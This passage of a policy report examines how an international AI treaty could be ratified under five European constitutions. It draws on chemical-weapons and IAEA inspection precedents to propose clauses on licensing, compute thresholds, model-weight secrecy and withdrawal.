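2. The OPCW announces its visit to the German government. For a challenge inspection, the treaty text reproduced by FAS, an American scientists' organisation, requires at least 12 hours' notice before the team reaches the country.
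3. A German escort group joins the inspectors. It comes from the Federal Export Office or, at military sites, from the Bundeswehr.
4. The leader of the escort orders the company to open rooms, show records or let staff answer questions. The company can challenge an order in a German court, but the inspection continues in the meantime.
5. If the inspectors want to search for evidence of a violation, a German regional court has to approve it. In an emergency, the leader of the escort can decide.
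6. If an inspector causes damage, the victim can sue Germany, which is liable as it would be for its own officials.

A company that obstructs an inspection faces a fine under German law. If the obstruction could seriously endanger Germany's foreign relations, those responsible can go to prison for up to five years.

The convention protects secrets through "managed access". During a challenge inspection, the host state may cover equipment, log off computers or limit inspectors to a few rooms that they choose at random. A company that keeps part of its site closed must show by other means that it does nothing forbidden there. The host state may also follow its constitutional rules on property and searches, according to a comment in the Austrian parliament's papers.

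The German government did not regard any of this as a transfer of sovereign powers. It explained that the inspectors could not give the company orders, so the leader of the escort had to turn their requests into German ones. The bill approving the treaty, the Deutscher Bundestag's *Gesetz zum Chemiewaffenübereinkommen* (1994), therefore relied on Article 59(2), and its reasons do not mention Article 24. The foreign affairs committee unanimously recommended both bills (Deutscher Bundestag, *Beschlußempfehlung und Bericht des Auswärtigen Ausschusses*, 1994). A 1998 Bundestag bill used the same escort rule for the treaty banning nuclear tests.

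### Nuclear inspectors and the Additional Protocol

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Germany, Italy and five other members of the European Communities signed an agreement on these checks in 1973, and Poland and Hungary later joined it. France, which has nuclear weapons, has a separate agreement.

Inspectors from Euratom, the EU's nuclear community, usually visit at the same time as the IAEA's, but under different legal powers. According to the preamble in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zu dem Übereinkommen vom 5. April 1973* (1973), the powers of the European institutions can take effect directly in the member states. The IAEA has no such power in Germany, so its inspectors need a German statute that obliges plants to admit them.

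The bill for that statute, the Deutscher Bundestag's *Ausführungsgesetz zum Verifikationsabkommen* (1979), lets the plant's operator refuse an inspector who goes beyond the detailed terms set for that plant. Euratom and the IAEA agree on these terms with the German government's consent. If the operator refuses, only a German authority can compel access, and the operator can challenge its decision in an administrative court.

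A 1971 Federal Constitutional Court ruling on business premises influenced this statute, though the court never heard a case about the statute itself. The Bundesrat cited the ruling when it asked for inspectors to have access only during business hours, and the government agreed. That limit would hardly restrict AI inspections, since data centres run day and night.

These inspections mainly covered material that countries had declared. After Iraq's secret weapons programme came to light in 1991, the IAEA developed the Additional Protocol, which has applied to Germany and Italy since 30 April 2004. It works as follows:

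1. The state declares more of its nuclear activities, including some research that uses no nuclear material.
2. The IAEA can ask to visit a place to check that the declaration is complete. It normally gives 24 hours' notice, or two hours if its inspectors are already at the site for another inspection.
3. The state may send an escort, as long as this does not delay the inspectors.
4. The inspectors look around, take environmental samples and measure radiation. The state can ask for managed access to protect commercial secrets or information that would help someone build a weapon.

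Germany's statute on the Protocol excludes measures that would endanger business secrets, as gesetze.legal's *§ 2 VerifZusAusfG* shows.

None of the five courts is known to have reviewed the chemical or nuclear inspections, so the German government's view that the inspectors have no sovereign powers is untested. That view fits the Eurocontrol decisions well, because a German authority decides whether to compel a company.

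An AI treaty can copy the escorts and the court orders, but it cannot rely on the same notice periods. In a challenge inspection, five days can pass between the announcement and access to the disputed buildings. A chemical plant can rarely remove every trace in that time, but an AI company could copy a model elsewhere and delete its records within hours. An AI agency would therefore need monitoring equipment that stays in place between visits. The 1994 bill offers a precedent by letting inspectors operate permanent instruments in plants that need a permit.

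### Who issues the decision

If the agency decides on licences directly, the same rules apply everywhere and no government can favour a laboratory it wants to win the AI race. If a national authority issues the decision based on the agency's finding, companies can still challenge it in their own courts, and a government can refuse to carry out a finding it considers outrageous.

The German court would not object in principle to direct decisions. The Hungarian court would probably object most strongly, as it did to the Unified Patent Court.

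Letting members decide on licences is less of a risk to safety than it seems, as long as every member's law forbids large training runs without one. If the national office is slow or the courts are overloaded, the company has to wait. The danger is that a member grants a licence against the agency's advice, because the other members may learn of it only after the model exists. The treaty should therefore require members to publish the agency's finding before granting a licence, and to wait, say, 30 days before a disputed licence takes effect.

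The treaty could let each country choose how the agency's decisions take effect. France's Constitutional Council accepted this approach for the European budget treaty of 2012. Germany could give the decisions direct effect, while Hungary could promise to issue its own decision within a few days. The national route is safer if the Hungarian office can reject a finding for reasons that it publishes, and the same is true of a German licensing office.

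For inspections, national orders are the better choice. They have worked for decades, and they avoid the French objection to international investigators who work alone.

### How fast the threshold can change

Even a threshold with a range can go out of date. Suppose developers need only a third as much computation each year to train a model of a given strength. A treaty that sets the threshold at 10^26 operations and lets the council lower it to 10^25 would then stay current for about two years. To last ten years, the range would have to extend down to about 10^21, and a threshold that low would cover many ordinary university projects. The German court would probably not consider so wide a range much of a limit on the council's power.

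A council that could set any threshold by majority vote would solve the technical problem. But the German court would probably find that the Bundestag had given a blanket authorisation, and the French Council would object that a majority could extend the agency's power against France's vote. If every parliament had to approve each change, the treaty would satisfy both courts but could be out of date for years.

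The chemical weapons treaty has a simplified procedure for changing its annexes. If the Executive Council recommends a change and no member objects within 90 days, the change is approved. The procedure covers only administrative and technical matters, and the German act of approval lets the government put such changes into force by ordinance. One such change, included in the OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention*, took effect in October 1999 and simplified reports on small shipments of saxitoxin, a poison that laboratories use in test kits. The German government did not present the ordinance until 2003, according to a paper reproduced by umwelt-online. The delay did no harm because the change only reduced paperwork.

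More important changes have also been slow. The nerve agent Novichok was used in an attack in Salisbury in March 2018, but a ban-list entry covering such substances did not take effect until June 2020.

The best compromise for AI is probably to let the council decide by majority within a range, and to let it go further temporarily. Limiting that temporary power to 90 days would be too short, since the German bill on chemical inspections became law 113 days after the government sent it to the Bundestag, even with unanimous committee support. Six months would be more realistic, and the French Council accepted an exception of that length for emergency visa rules in the Maastricht Treaty. After six months, the lower threshold would continue only in countries whose parliaments had approved it.

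This would allow thresholds to differ between countries, and companies could move their training to the country with the most lenient threshold. The members could respond by restricting sales of advanced chips to countries that had not approved the change. Germany might not welcome such pressure, but the Bundestag would still be free to reject the change.

### Who can see the model data

The case for secrecy is much stronger for AI than for most kinds of inspection, because a model's weights are often both the thing to be tested and the company's most valuable secret. A nuclear inspector, by contrast, can weigh plutonium without learning how a reactor works.

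The courts would accept an agency that keeps secrets from the public, but not one that nobody can check. The German court would object if the Bundestag had to approve payments blindly or if a company had no fair hearing, and the Italian court could object on behalf of a single person. None of the courts requires members of parliament to see model weights.

Existing inspection systems reduce this conflict by setting out in advance what inspectors need to see. The German nuclear bill requires operators to identify sensitive information when they describe their plant, so that the inspection terms can account for it. The chemical treaty has a confidentiality annex, which is as legally binding as the treaty's articles, according to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article-by-Article Analysis*.

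An AI treaty could require model weights to stay on the company's premises. Inspectors would test the model there on offline equipment and take away only the results. If the company appealed, tribunal members could visit the site and repeat the tests. Parliaments would receive figures on licences, refusals, costs and security incidents, with more detail in a closed session if they had to approve a payment.

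Managed access needs some adjustment for AI inspections, because covering a screen in an AI laboratory may hide the evidence the inspectors came for, whereas in a chemical plant it may hide only a trade secret. A company should therefore be able to limit who sees the material and how, but not withhold it altogether from both the inspectors and the tribunal.

### How easily a member can leave

A short notice period would help a member that wanted to start a forbidden training run. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003 and tested its first bomb in October 2006. Building an AI model could take much less time, especially if a country already had the chips.

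Even so, the treaty needs a withdrawal clause. Without one, the French Constitutional Council would probably require a constitutional amendment, and the German Constitutional Court might object too.

Arms-control treaties are quite easy to leave. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice and the Chemical Weapons Convention requires 90 days. Under both, a country must also say which extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. The EU treaties let membership continue for up to two years after a country gives notice. A twelve-month notice period in an AI treaty would be long for arms control but shorter than the EU period, which the German court has already accepted.

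The treaty can also make a sudden exit less useful. A member that gives notice could immediately lose access to shared computing centres and new shipments of chips, while inspections continue until the notice period ends. Inspectors could keep checking any training run that began before that date until it finishes. These duties have a clear end, which should make them acceptable in France.

### Sample clauses for version C

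The following clauses put these compromises into plain words. The numbers are examples.

1. **Licences.** "No one may start a training run of more than 10^26 operations without a licence. The agency shall decide within 30 days and shall approve every run that meets the safety conditions in Annex 1."
2. **Effect.** "When it ratifies, each member shall choose whether the agency's decisions apply directly in its territory or a national authority decides on the agency's finding. Decisions that apply directly take precedence over national statutes. A national authority that rejects a finding shall publish its reasons, and any licence it grants takes effect after 30 days."
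3. **Threshold.** "The council may move the threshold between 10^25 and 10^27 by a two-thirds vote. In an emergency it may set a lower threshold for six months. After that, the lower threshold applies only in countries whose parliaments have approved it."
4. **Limits.** "The agency has only the powers listed in this treaty. It may not create crimes, use force or borrow money."
5. **Inspections.** "National officials shall order and lead each inspection and shall begin it within 12 hours of the agency's request. They need a judge's approval to search for evidence, except in an emergency."
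6. **Secrets.** "Model weights stay on the company's premises. The agency and the tribunal may test them there. The company shall learn at least the essence of any evidence against it."
7. **Tribunal.** "Anyone harmed by the agency may go to an independent tribunal, which shall rule within two months. It may cancel a decision, award damages and decide whether the agency has exceeded its powers. National courts may send it questions."
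8. **Reasons.** "The agency shall publish its reasons for every general rule, including the expected costs for people and companies outside its field."
9. **Money.** "No member shall pay more than the maximum in Annex 2, even if other members do not pay, unless its parliament agrees."
10. **Duration.** "A member may leave with twelve months' notice. The agency's power to license ends after ten years unless the members renew it under their own constitutional rules."

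Governments with leading laboratories would probably dislike the first clause most and the fifth least. The second clause is the least legally certain because no court has considered a treaty that offers this choice.

### A ratification order for the five countries

The Lisbon Treaty is a useful guide to timing, because all five countries had to ratify the same text. The table gives times in months from the day governments sign the AI treaty, and the last column shows what to expect if nothing goes badly wrong.

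| Country | Begin in month | Lisbon Treaty, from signing to ratification | Main hurdle for version C | Likely ratification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 0 | 2 months | Constitutional amendment | Month 10 |
| Germany | 2 | 21 months | Constitutional complaint | Months 14 to 20 |
| Poland | 2 | 22 months | Two thirds or a referendum, then the President | Month 24 or later |
| Hungary | 6 | 2 months | Constitutional amendment | Month 9 |
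| Italy | 6 | 8 months | Ordinary statute | Month 14 |

France should begin the ratification process at once, because its Constitutional Council can review the treaty as soon as France has signed it and usually rules within weeks. If the Council finds a clause ambiguous, the signatory states can agree on a joint declaration before the other parliaments vote. Germany and Poland should start next because they need the most time. Hungary and Italy can wait to see what the French Council decides.

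The German estimate allows four months for parliament and eight to fourteen months for the court. When parliament voted on the patent court a second time, the President signed the act about eight months after the Bundesrat approved it, but the Constitutional Court had taken almost three years to decide the first complaint. France could also take much longer than the estimate in the table. It needed almost 23 months to ratify the statute of the International Criminal Court, including the time to amend its constitution.

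Elections could also change the majorities. The UN Secretary-General hopes governments will finish a treaty by late 2027. France would have a new president by then, and Poland is due to elect a new parliament that autumn.

Each country should pass its implementing statute together with its approval of the treaty. Germany did this for chemical weapons, but its nuclear bill came two years after IAEA inspectors started work, because one country blocked a planned European regulation. The German reporting office also needs time to prepare. The 1994 chemical weapons bill brought some duties into force about six months before the treaty, since the first reports were due 30 days after the treaty took effect.

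The treaty's entry into force should not depend on ratification by any one of the five countries. The chemical weapons treaty took effect 180 days after the 65th ratification, more than four years after it opened for signature. An AI treaty could require fewer ratifications, but it would need enough countries with advanced chips and large data centres to be worthwhile.

Governments could save time by drafting two treaties and signing both on the same day. The first would cover reports and inspections under national orders, and all five countries could probably approve it by ordinary statute. The second would add licences. The agency could then collect reports and visit data centres even if licensing were challenged in court.

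### Signs that a case is coming

In Germany, the first sign of a court challenge is usually disagreement among the experts at a Bundestag committee hearing. If some argue that the treaty needs a two-thirds majority, a complainant can use their opinions. Another sign is a campaign to recruit complainants; more than 11,000 people joined one complaint against the euro rescue fund.

In France, the clearest sign that a treaty may be referred to the Constitutional Council is an opposition group of at least 60 deputies or 60 senators calling it unconstitutional during the debate. The government can avoid this uncertainty by making the referral itself, as Chirac and Jospin did with the treaty creating the International Criminal Court.

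In Poland, the President can send a treaty to the Constitutional Tribunal before he signs it, so his public comments before the vote are the best indication of whether he will. In Hungary, a minister or the ombudsman might ask the Constitutional Court for a general interpretation of the constitution without challenging the treaty directly.

In Italy, constitutional objections to the treaty will probably not surface before ratification. A case is most likely to begin when the agency claims immunity from a suit by someone it has harmed, or when a prosecutor charges a developer with an offence that refers to the agency's standards. A judge's order referring the question to the Constitutional Court is public, so the agency would have some time to correct a faulty rule before the Court decided.
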